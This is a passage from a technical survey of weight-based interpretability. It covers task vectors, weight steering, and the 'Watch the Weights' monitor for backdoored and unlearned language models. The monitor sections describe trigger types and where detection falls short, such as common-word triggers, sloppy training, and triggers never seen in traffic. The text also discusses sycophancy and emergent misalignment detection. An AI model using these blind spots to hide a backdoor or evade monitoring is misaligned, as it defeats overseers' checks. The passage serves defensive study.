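All the metrics in this section use a matrix's singular values and ignore its singular directions. In an image classifier with 1,000 categories, the final weight matrix $W$ has one column per category. Shuffling those columns, so that "cat" gets the weights for "teapot" and so on, makes nearly every answer wrong. Yet the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$ stay the same, and so do the exponent, the norms, the stable rank and the free energy. Ordinary training would not produce such a matrix, which is why spectra can track accuracy in practice. That connection depends on how training usually goes, because the eigenvalues do not determine what the network computes.

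Wilson and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly permuted labels, so the network could learn nothing from them that would carry over to new images. Their heavy-tailed distribution still fitted the weights very well. After the network had memorized the labels, the free energy still tracked its test loss, but the absolute level of the free energy didn't distinguish the trained network from the untrained one.

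Spectra sometimes contain a little information about the task. In Meng and Yao's experiments with $K$ classes, the spectrum had $K-1$ or $K$ spikes once the classes were far enough apart. Someone could use the spikes to count the classes, but not to learn what any of them was.

The spectrum is even less useful for detecting a hidden behaviour. Adding a weight difference $\Delta W$ to a matrix cannot move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta W$, so a light fine-tune can install a backdoor while barely changing the matrix's spectrum. Even from a clear shift, an auditor could not identify the backdoor's trigger or topic unless someone had trained a classifier on models with known backdoors. The link to behaviour would then come from the labels on those models.

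## The view that subtracting two models isolates what was learned: task vectors

Light fine-tuning can leave a matrix's spectrum almost unchanged, but subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's removes everything the two models share. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) claimed that the remaining difference can be used to transfer a skill between models. Adding it to a model improves performance on the task, and subtracting it worsens performance. This method, called task arithmetic, belongs in class (c) because the arithmetic doesn't require running a model, but all the evidence about its effects comes from running the edited models.

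### Negation, addition and analogy

Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights and $\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$ the task vector for task $t$. The edited model has weights

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{new}},$$

and the three operations differ only in $\tau_{\text{new}}$:

$$-\tau \ \ \text{(negation)}, \qquad \sum_i \tau_i \ \ \text{(addition)}, \qquad \tau_C + (\tau_B - \tau_A) \ \ \text{(analogy)}.$$

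The last is for tasks where A is to B as C is to D, and it should improve the model on D. $\lambda$ sets how far the weights move, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing edited models on held-out data. The interesting cases are edited models that no training run produced. With one vector and $\lambda = 1$, the edited model is the fine-tuned model again, so its good performance is not evidence that subtraction isolates what was learned.

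To make GPT-2 Large less toxic by negation, they first fine-tuned it on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. A classifier judged 57% of the fine-tuned model's outputs toxic, against 4.8% for the base model. Subtracting the task vector from the base model reduced its rate to 0.8%, or 8 of the 1,000 outputs sampled. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Using a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity. Training the model directly to do badly on toxic comments also removed the toxic outputs, but perplexity rose above $10^{10}$, so the model was useless.

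The addition experiments used CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions, and eight datasets that included car models, satellite photos and handwritten digits. Adding the vectors for two tasks gave a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialized models. The best model made with all eight vectors kept 91.2% of the specialized models' accuracy.

The analogy experiment concerned sentiment in Yelp reviews, without using any labelled Yelp reviews for training. Ilharco and colleagues combined three fine-tunes of the text model T5:

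$$\hat\tau_{\text{Yelp, sentiment}} = \tau_{\text{Amazon, sentiment}} + (\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}}).$$

The two vectors in brackets come from training on unlabelled reviews. For T5-base, accuracy was 93.0%, against 92.3% for a model fine-tuned only on Amazon sentiment and 93.4% for one trained on labelled Yelp reviews. Gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points across three model sizes, including when Yelp and Amazon swapped roles. These gains support the view much less strongly than the toxicity result does.

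### Linearization around the base model

A neural network is not a linear function of its weights, so there is no obvious reason for sums of weight changes to produce sums of skills. One explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that a straight-line approximation holds:

$$\text{change in output for input } x \;\approx\; \tau^{\top} g(x).$$

The gradient $g(x)$ lists how much the base model's output for $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. Where the linear approximation holds, adding two task vectors adds their effects on the output, and subtracting one exactly reverses its effect.

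A related argument treats task vectors as approximate gradients of the training loss. After one step of gradient descent on all the data for task $t$, the task vector is $-\eta\nabla L_t(\theta_0)$, where $L_t$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. The sum of several such vectors equals the update from one step of training on all the tasks together. Later steps break the equality because each model's gradient is then evaluated at its own weights. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) develops this argument, which fits an observation by Ilharco and colleagues that a task vector gets close to its final direction early in fine-tuning.

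Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the straight-line explanation directly. They took ordinary task vectors and put them into the linearized model, for which the formula above is exact. If linearity explained task arithmetic, little should change. They also fine-tuned the linearized model itself, so that its vectors suited it. These are their results for the smallest CLIP model, averaged over the eight tasks:

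| Model and vectors | Accuracy (%) after adding all eight | Same, as % of single-task accuracy | Accuracy (%) on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no edit | 48.4 | – | 48.4 |
| Ordinary model, ordinary vectors | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| Linearized model, ordinary vectors | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| Linearized model, its own vectors | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |

With ordinary task vectors, the linearized model gained 8.7 points over the base, while the real model gained 23. The linear part therefore explains well under half of the gain from addition. But the linearized model kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy and lost a task more completely when that task's vector was subtracted, so its tasks interfered less with one another.

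### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that task arithmetic needs a different property, which they call weight disentanglement. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, with no overlap between tasks. A model has the property for a given set of task vectors if

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i) & \text{if } x \in D_i,\\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ is in none of them.}\end{cases}$$

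On satellite photos, the merged model must behave as if only the satellite vector had been added, and on inputs outside the eight tasks, as if no vector had been added. The definition requires only that each vector leave the outputs on other tasks' inputs unchanged. It doesn't require good performance or linearity, since each vector may change the outputs on its own task's inputs in any way.

To measure how nearly a model meets the definition, they run it with one vector, then with two, and count how often the second changes the answer:

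$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \Pr_{x\sim D_t}\big[\text{prediction with } \alpha_t\tau_t \neq \text{prediction with } \alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2\big].$$

Measuring this disentanglement error requires inputs from both tasks but no labels. In CLIP, the error was small near the base model and grew once the coefficients went above 1, which fits the finding that the best coefficient is usually below 1.

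Pre-training was essential for combining task vectors. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a randomly initialized vision transformer on each of the eight tasks, and the separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy. Adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. All eight models started from the same weights, so a shared starting point is not enough to make task vectors combine.

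Linearity isn't sufficient either. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, point out that in a linearized model, task $t$ leaves another task alone only if

$$\tau_t^{\top} g(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of the other task.}$$

A model with two weights shows why this is a demanding condition. Let the output be $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. Task A has one input, $(1,0)$, with correct output 1. Task B has two inputs, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, both with correct output 1. Gradient descent gives the task vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The merged model still gets A right, but it returns 2 and 0 on B's inputs. The tasks interfere even though the model is exactly linear and the task vectors are exactly orthogonal, because B's inputs use the weight that A changed, and no one could tell that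 from the two vectors alone.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that weight disentanglement comes from a property of the base model called task-feature specialization, in which each task relies on its own columns of a weight matrix and no two tasks share a column. They prove that specialization guarantees disentanglement under linearization, and that it also makes the columns used by different tasks orthogonal. The angles between columns in a CLIP model cluster tightly around 90 degrees, but this is weak evidence for specialization because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly orthogonal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that full specialization rarely holds in practice, because tasks share features.

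Both papers change the training instead. Liu and colleagues penalize weight differences whose columns are not orthogonal, while Iurada and colleagues update only the weights to which the base model's outputs are least sensitive. Both methods improve task arithmetic, but with either one, some of the structure in a weight difference may come from the training recipe and have little to do with the task.

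### Which tasks combine

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove results for a nonlinear transformer without assuming linearization. The model has one layer with one attention head, and each task is a yes-or-no question decided by which of two opposite patterns appears more often in the input. A number $\alpha$ is positive if the tasks are aligned (learning one helps with the other), negative if they are contradictory (learning one hurts the other), and zero if they are irrelevant to each other. For irrelevant or aligned tasks, they prove that the model $\theta_0 + \tau_1 + \lambda\tau_2$ can do both if $\lambda \ge 1 - \alpha + \beta$, where $\beta$ is a small constant. Subtracting $\tau_2$ provably removes the second task and keeps the first if the tasks are irrelevant or contradictory.

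They illustrated this with coloured handwritten digits, which the model has to classify as odd or even. In the aligned case, odd digits tend to be red and even ones green in both datasets. In the contradictory case, the second dataset reverses the colours.

| Relation | Goal | Best $\lambda$ | Accuracy on task 1 (%) | Accuracy on task 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Learn both | 1.4 | 91.8 | 88.4 |
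| Irrelevant | Forget task 2 | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | Learn both | 0.2 | 95.6 | 92.5 |
| Aligned | Forget task 2 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | Learn both | 0.6 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| Contradictory | Forget task 2 | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

For aligned tasks, the best way to forget the second task was to subtract nothing, since any subtraction damaged the first task at least as much as the second. The 5.0% in the last row is far below the 50% or so that guessing would score, so the edited model has learned to give the wrong answer rather than forgotten the task. Li and colleagues also checked their predictions on an unlearning task with Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, but their proofs cover only the one-layer model.

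Most of the evidence on addition comes from CLIP, which can take on a new classification task without new parameters because it compares images with text. In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) tested addition on image-only models. For each task, they trained a new final layer with the rest of the network frozen (linear probing), then fine-tuned the rest and added the resulting task vectors. They found a region of low disentanglement error around the base model for every kind of pre-training they tested, and concluded that disentanglement is a general consequence of pre-training.

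Low error close to the base model would not be enough, however, because the error is zero for any network at $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0$.

The merging results suggest that the region didn't extend far enough to be of much use. The best scaling coefficients lay between 0 and 0.15, and the best one for DINO, a model pre-trained without labels, was exactly 0. Addition improved on linear probing alone by at most 3.6 points.

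### Interference between tasks

Task interference is the damage that one task's weight changes do to another task. Early remedies treated weights individually. *TIES-Merging* (2023) splits each task vector into signs and magnitudes, because when two tasks need to move the same weight in opposite directions, their changes partly cancel.

Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, work with whole matrices instead, using the SVD of each layer's weight difference. Two tasks with one direction each are enough to show the idea. Let $\Delta_1 = \sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$ and $\Delta_2 = \sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}$. When the merged layer receives task 1's input direction $v_1$, the change in its output is

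$$(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)v_1 = \sigma_1u_1 + \sigma_2(v_2^{\top}v_1)\,u_2.$$

The second term is the interference. It disappears if the input directions are orthogonal. Otherwise, its component along task 1's output direction is $\sigma_2(v_2^{\top}v_1)(u_2^{\top}u_1)$, which may strengthen or weaken what task 1 learned. Gargiulo and colleagues combine these inner products between all the tasks' singular vectors into a score called singular task interference. Their merging method makes the vectors of different tasks closer to orthogonal before adding them. The score needs only the weight files, so it is a class (a) measurement. In Crisostomi's thesis, which includes this work, lower scores went with higher accuracy in merges of 8, 14 and 20 tasks.

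A simpler measure is the cosine similarity between two whole task vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. Ilharco and colleagues found that most of their pairs were close to orthogonal and suggested that this was why addition worked. But a cosine of zero can conceal a complete overlap. Take

$$\Delta_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & -2\end{pmatrix}.$$

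Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives $2 - 2 = 0$, so the cosine is zero, although both matrices use the same two directions. Adding the matrices turns task 1's changes of 2 and 1 into 3 and −1. Something similar happens in real models. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding from *No Task Left Behind* (2025) that cosine similarity is only weakly related to the benefit of merging, and that the cosine can be small even when the strongest singular directions overlap heavily.

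Even the singular vectors are only a proxy for the damage, because it also depends on the other task's inputs, as in the two-weight model above.

### Contrastive weight directions

An ordinary task vector contains everything the fine-tune learned, including the format and subject matter of its training data. Contrastive weight steering, which researchers introduced in 2025, tries to cancel the unwanted part with a second fine-tune. They train one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, and subtract:

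$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_- = \tau_+ - \tau_-.$$

Subtracting one copy from the other removes whatever both learned equally. The bracket in the analogy formula is similar, since subtracting Amazon text from Yelp text removes what the two have in common.

They made the training data by asking the model simple questions with a system prompt (a standing instruction) to show either the trait or its opposite. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned LoRA adapters on the answers. Adding $w$ to the original model, or to another fine-tune of it, should strengthen the trait, and subtracting $w$ should weaken it.

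They compared this with activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. They tested a version called persona vectors, which computes that vector from the difference in activations between answers with and without the trait. The main test was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On questions further from the training data than those in earlier evaluations, activation steering was surprisingly weak and weight steering did better, especially at changing the claims in the answers rather than only their tone.

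A second experiment used training data that encouraged sycophancy by accident. The model learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user had already suggested an answer. The suggestion was always right in training and always wrong in the test. Weight steering again reduced the tendency to agree more effectively than activation steering did.

Results for other behaviours were similar but less clear. When the researchers steered models towards "evil" choices in multiple-choice questions, activation steering generalized less well than weight steering to direct answers. When the models reasoned first, the exact format of the question mattered a great deal, and activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. The researchers also trained models never to refuse mathematics problems, then tried to restore refusals for harmful requests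 phrased as mathematics problems. Weight steering restored them, while activation steering with the same refusal data did not. But mixing the refusal examples into the training, without any weight arithmetic, also generalized surprisingly well.

The comparison covers only one method of activation steering, and the researchers checked side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests. But they did little to optimize weight steering, so it might do better than they report.

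The same directions might also be useful for monitoring. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between an "evil" direction and the weight differences from two groups of fine-tunes, those that had this effect and controls. Apart from a few odd cases, the similarity distinguished the two groups. Once the reference direction exists, this check doesn't require running the new model or finding a prompt that makes it misbehave.

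The monitor outputs one number of uncertain reliability, and a developer would not learn from it what the model does wrong or when. Its reference direction also comes from misbehaviour that people already know how to elicit, so it may miss subtler kinds. The researchers add that it would fail if bad behaviour arose from a model's reasoning during use rather than from training that had pushed its weights towards a bad persona.

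### From an effect to a meaning

The experiments show that particular directions in weight space have particular effects. In the toxicity experiment, the random vector rules out the possibility that any change of the same size would have worked. But the direction may not represent only toxicity. The toxic training texts were also short, informal online comments, so the vector presumably contains some of that style. In one of Ilharco and colleagues' baselines, fine-tuning on non-toxic comments from the same source, which should make the model write more like a commenter, lowered toxic outputs to 1.8%. Loss of the comment style therefore probably doesn't account for the fall to 0.8%. That result doesn't show that the edited model kept the style, though, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a poor test of it.

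Labels leave out side effects too. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest CLIP model on the eight image tasks, its average accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. A vector labelled "traffic signs" therefore also partly encodes a loss of accuracy on ordinary objects. Subtracting the vectors lowered ImageNet accuracy slightly, to 60.9%, rather than raising it. A random vector lowered it to 61.5%, so most of this smaller loss could come from simply disturbing the weights.

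Adding a task vector can also improve a model on tasks other than the one the vector is labelled with. For example, the vector for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, can improve accuracy on photographs of house numbers. For each of four language tasks, Ilharco and colleagues also searched 427 public fine-tunes for a vector that would improve a T5 model already trained on that task. The best vectors raised average accuracy from 78.1% to 78.6%. This gain is small, and they found it by testing hundreds of candidates.

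The vector's effect also depends on the other vectors it is combined with. *AdaRank* (2025) reports that adding the strongest singular component of one task to a merged model can hurt performance on the other tasks more than it helps the first. The same component can therefore help in one model and do net harm in another.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what each vector was for because they had chosen the training data, and they confirmed it by running the edited model on suitable inputs. If the eight CLIP vectors were unlabeled, the arithmetic would still work, but you couldn't tell from it which vector was for satellite photos. Someone who knew the eight tasks could find out by adding each vector to the base model and testing the result on all of them. They could also compare the unlabeled vectors with labeled ones from other fine-tunes of the same base. Ilharco and colleagues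 found higher cosine similarities between related tasks, such as the two satellite datasets, so this could work without running the model, but only for tasks that already have a labeled vector in the collection.

A backdoor is even harder to identify this way, because adding the fine-tune's weight difference to the base model only recreates the suspect model, which behaves normally until someone happens to use the trigger. Subtracting the difference from the suspect model restores the base model, so an auditor who has the base can remove the backdoor without learning what it was.

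## The view that the main directions of a weight difference can be read directly

Adding an unlabelled task vector to a model changes its behaviour, but the addition alone doesn't show how. Some researchers think they can find out by splitting each weight difference into its singular directions. They think the strongest directions correspond to things the model learned in fine-tuning, and that a person can work out what each one is for, either from the texts that produce activations along it or by translating it into words. Translation is the older method, and researchers originally used it on single models.

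### Reading one model through its vocabulary

The simplest case is the token readout of a single hidden unit. It multiplies the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary item, by column $w_j$ of an MLP's down projection:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\, w_j.$$

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, the row for "whale" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "tax" is $(0, 1)$. A hidden unit that adds $(3, 1)$ to the stream raises the score for "whale" by 3 and the score for "tax" by 1, so it makes "whale" more likely relative to "tax" whenever it is active.

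Geva and co-workers reported in 2022 that in real transformers these vectors promote recognizable concepts. Dar and co-workers extended the method to many other parameters the same year. Millidge and Black, also in 2022, applied the idea to the singular vectors of weight matrices and called the vectors "highly interpretable". *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) makes the weaker claim that they are often interpretable. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes the singular directions of MLP matrices as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that must first be trained on a model's activations. None of these readings requires running the model, so they belong in class (a).

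The strongest direction may be the hardest to interpret. Brown studied singular directions in image classifiers and found that the top one was systematically less interpretable. In VGG-16, it tended to encode something like fur or hair, a texture that many classes share. Volume is also a problem. Llama-2 7B has about 350,000 MLP hidden units, and an auditor who printed a word list for each could not tell which lists mattered.

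Every matrix has singular directions, but a model's mechanisms need not align with them. Parameter decomposition tries to learn a better split. Braun and co-workers, and then Bushnaq and co-workers (both 2025), use optimization to find components that add up to the model's weights, with only a few needed for any one input. This approach also studies the weights, but finding the components requires running the model on data, because the components needed depend on the input. Zhong and Raghunathan noted that the approach had not yet been shown to scale.

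### Watch the Weights

*Watch the Weights* (ICLR 2026) narrows the search by decomposing the weight difference instead of the weights. For every layer, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's attention-output and MLP-down matrices from the fine-tuned model's and keep the 20 left singular vectors $u_i$ with the largest singular values from each difference. This gives 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a 32-layer model, without running any inputs.

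They offer an idealized argument for why a learned behaviour should end up in so few directions. Suppose a matrix $W$ receives the same input $v$ at every training step. With output $z = Wv$ and loss $f_t$ at step $t$, the gradient is always a column vector times $v^{\top}$, so after $T$ steps of size $\eta$

$$\Delta W = -\eta \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_z f_t\Big) v^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank 1, with one input direction and one output direction, however long the training lasts. A backdoor comes fairly close to this case because the same trigger appears in many training examples. But in a real fine-tune, $v$ changes as earlier layers change, and thousands of unrelated examples add their own terms. Zhong and Raghunathan also build on a finding by Jain and co-workers that safety fine-tuning changes activations most along the top singular vectors of the weight difference.

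Using the directions does require running the fine-tuned model. When a writer receives the input pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds more of $u_i$ to the residual stream than the base model's matrix would. The monitor therefore computes the cosine similarity between $u_i$ and the activation at each token, and records the lowest and highest values that ordinary conversations produce. If a new conversation produces a value outside this range at any token, for any $u_i$, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range to include that value. It tracks both ends of the range because a singular vector has no fixed sign.

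The false-alarm rate has a simple bound. Suppose the monitor has seen $n-1$ ordinary conversations and one more arrives from the same source. For a given direction, each of the $n$ conversations is equally likely to have the lowest value, so the new one falls below the old range with probability $1/n$. It goes above the range with the same probability. With $t$ directions,

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}.$$

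The bound is loose in practice. Zhong and Raghunathan skip the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model, and they keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. The bound is therefore about 10% after 45,000 conversations, while the measured rates in their backdoor tests were below 1%. One likely reason is that an unusual conversation falls outside many ranges at once, and the bound counts each violation separately. The bound also assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic, and it doesn't cover missed detections.

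### Backdoors

The main test used models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan set the ranges on a mix of WildChat and UltraChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations, and then ran prompts with triggers through the models. The table gives the percentage flagged before the model began to answer and after it had finished. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, here with poisoned training feedback.

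| Fine-tune | Trigger | Flagged before answer (%) | Flagged after answer (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100 | 100 | 0.36 |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100 | 100 | 0.38 |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27.27 | 66.67 | 0.24 |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100 | 100 | 0.42 |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Full (15 checkpoints) | One rare word | 100 | 100 | 0.56 |
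| Full (15 checkpoints) | Two words together | 100 | 100 | 0.59 |
| Full (15 checkpoints) | Either of two words | 93.06 | 93.33 | 0.60 |
| PPO (5 models) | An odd string | 99.74 | 99.81 | 0.70 |

The range of 93% to 100% for completions in the text of *Watch the Weights* leaves out the third row, a model called "mtba" that responds to "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think detection was poor because "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in the calibration conversations, so the ranges already included their effects. They trained a new version with three rare words and describe the result as much better. Detection before the answer rose from 27.27% to 52.53%, but detection after the answer rose only from 66.67% to 69.70%, so common words can explain only part of the problem. The new model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

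Training quality also affected detection. In an earlier version of the paper, the models were fully fine-tuned on a small, inconsistent dataset and produced incoherent text. Detection after the answer was then 99% for the one-word trigger, 56% for two words together and 73% for either of two words. Better data raised these rates to 100%, 100% and 93%. The near-perfect results therefore apply to cleanly trained backdoors, and carelessly trained ones might be harder to detect.

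It's also not clear that the monitor responds to the backdoor itself. In the full fine-tunes, it flagged every prompt with the one-word trigger or the two-word combination at step 100, but the harmful behaviour only became reliable at around step 250. By step 100 the model had evidently learned something about the trigger. A harmless fine-tune on text full of some unusual string might lead the monitor to flag that string too. Petrowitsch and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously tested model diffing methods on controls trained with the trigger and normal answers.

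Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with two others on the five PPO models. Theirs caught 98.72% to 100% of triggered prompts. One of the others measures the distance between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on a given prompt. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught 11.50% to 97.44%, depending on the model. Safety training and poisoning both move the activations, and a single distance can't separate them. The other, BEAT, uses only outputs and looks for text that stops the model from refusing a harmful request when added to the request. It caught at most 31.95% at the same false-alarm rate. However, these chat data were much more varied than the short prompts in BEAT's original evaluation, and they contained harmless instructions, such as requests for a summary, that have the same effect as a trigger.

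In one PPO model, a single weight direction separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in activations, also separated them when given 313 triggered prompts, but not when given 10. The weight direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, and choosing it for the demonstration required knowing the trigger. The full monitor doesn't require this choice because it tracks all the directions.

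### Unlearned topics, and doing without the base model

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic. The monitor's results were more uneven when it checked for conversations that touched on such topics. After the model answered, the monitor flagged 91.00% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95.42% of harmful questions in a model trained with a method called circuit breakers. But for Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged only 36.21%. False alarms on the calibration conversations stayed below 2%.

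These tests needed more prior knowledge than the backdoor tests. Zhong and Raghunathan used another language model to remove the unlearned topic from the calibration conversations, which required knowing the topic in advance. They also found that removing a flagged direction from the activations can partly restore unlearned material in some models.

Because the base model is not always available, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights themselves. On the five PPO models, this version flagged 7.35%, 100%, 45.05%, 43.13% and 100% of triggered conversations after the answer, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. On the first model, it did no better than flagging conversations at random. They suspect that noise left over from the random initial weights is the cause. Much of what a pretrained matrix encodes is also unrelated to the fine-tune, so the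 strongest directions of the whole matrix may not reflect what fine-tuning changed.

### Auditing three public models

Auditors can also use these directions for an open-ended audit, by reading the conversations that score highest and lowest on each direction and guessing what it responds to. In the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, 94 of these conversations mentioned him by name, compared with at most four in each of five other models.

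Zhong and Raghunathan then ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each end of each direction, they sampled 10 of the 30 most extreme conversations and cut each off at the token that produced the extreme value. GPT-5.1 summarized each set of 10 in at most ten words. They read some of these summaries, had another language model pick out interesting ones, and counted keywords. Because OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, they could also estimate how much of it concerned each topic.

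| Topic | Labels, OLMo | Labels, Qwen | Labels, Llama | OLMo instruction data (%) | OLMo preference data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 16 | 61 | 67 | 1.13 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | 15 | 23 | 64 | 7.74 | 4.84 |
| Translation | 37 | 86 | 24 | 5.57 | 7.30 |
| Marketing | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.77 | 3.71 |
| Politics | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3.74 | 1.74 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

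The most interesting result is the emoji count for Qwen, because Zhong and Raghunathan knew of no earlier report that Qwen used emoji unusually often. To check it, they gave all three models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit had correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest user, but it had not revealed the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

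The check compares the three fine-tuned models with one another but doesn't compare Qwen with its own base model, so it can't show that fine-tuning introduced the habit. Some of the labels are also only loosely about emoji. One published example for Qwen is "ordinary multilingual words, characters, or emojis", and another lists emoji alongside accents and non-Latin scripts.

A second check looked at step-by-step reasoning, which appeared in more labels for Qwen (11) and Llama (18) than for OLMo (3). The models answered 30 competition mathematics problems without being asked to reason in steps. Qwen used the word "first" in 76.67% of its answers, Llama in 70.0% and OLMo in 30.0%. This fits the labels, although the word is a crude measure of reasoning.

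OLMo's training data matches the labels less well. Emoji and Midjourney are rare in both the data and the labels. But politics makes up 3.74% of the instruction data and appears in no label, while refusals make up 1.13% and appear in as many labels as mathematics, which is about seven times as common in the data. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training on a topic need not change a model much, since OLMo solves only 8.5% of the problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, despite all the mathematics in its training data. That's a reasonable defence, because a weight difference reflects changes in the model, not the contents of a dataset. But it weakens the data comparison as a test, because a mismatch then doesn't count against the method, even though a match counts in its favour. Zhong and Raghunathan recommend relying mainly on behavioural checks.

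The short labels also lose information. At one end of a Llama direction, two of the ten sampled conversations, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese political doctrine. The other eight were about topics such as programming, Japanese grammar and the First World War. The ten-word label mentions only sentences cut off in the middle. Someone who read only the top conversation would have called the direction political, but the keyword search counted no political labels for Llama. OLMo's count of zero could have the same cause.

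A random direction would also have a highest and a lowest conversation, and GPT-5.1 would label those too. Some topics may therefore appear because they are common or oddly formatted in the traffic, regardless of the fine-tune. Comparing the counts with those for random directions would help show which topics reflect the fine-tune.

The audit's most serious limit, which Zhong and Raghunathan state themselves, is that it can find only behaviours that occur in the traffic. If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the audit will miss the backdoor even if one of its directions encodes it perfectly. An auditor who reads the directions this way therefore still needs the right inputs, a need that analysing weights was supposed to remove.

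### From a direction to a list of words

Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid the need for traffic by going back to the vocabulary. They take the strongest left singular vectors of each writer's weight difference and turn them into token readouts. The simplest way to do this is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for reading activations. It treats a direction from the middle of the network as if it had already reached the output. For a direction $x$ in a stream with $d$ dimensions, the scores are

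$$s(x) = W_U\,\text{norm}\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right),$$

where "norm" is the model's final normalization step and $\sqrt{d}$ is the length of a typical activation. For a singular vector $u$, which has length 1, this reduces to $\sqrt{d}\,W_U(g \odot u)$, where $g$ is a stored list of scaling factors, one per coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. This readout needs only the weight files.

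The weakness is that later layers may turn the direction into something else. Gurnee and co-workers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026 to correct for this. It measures how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer $L$, at that position and all later ones, and averages the result over ordinary text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big].$$

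The result is one $d \times d$ matrix per layer, and the readout of $u$ becomes $s(J_\ell u)$. In the two-word model from before, take the direction $u = (0, 1)$, which the logit lens reads as "tax". Suppose later layers respond to each unit of this direction by adding three units in the direction of "whale". The original direction also stays in the stream, so

$$J_\ell\, u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

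and the J-lens reads it as "whale".

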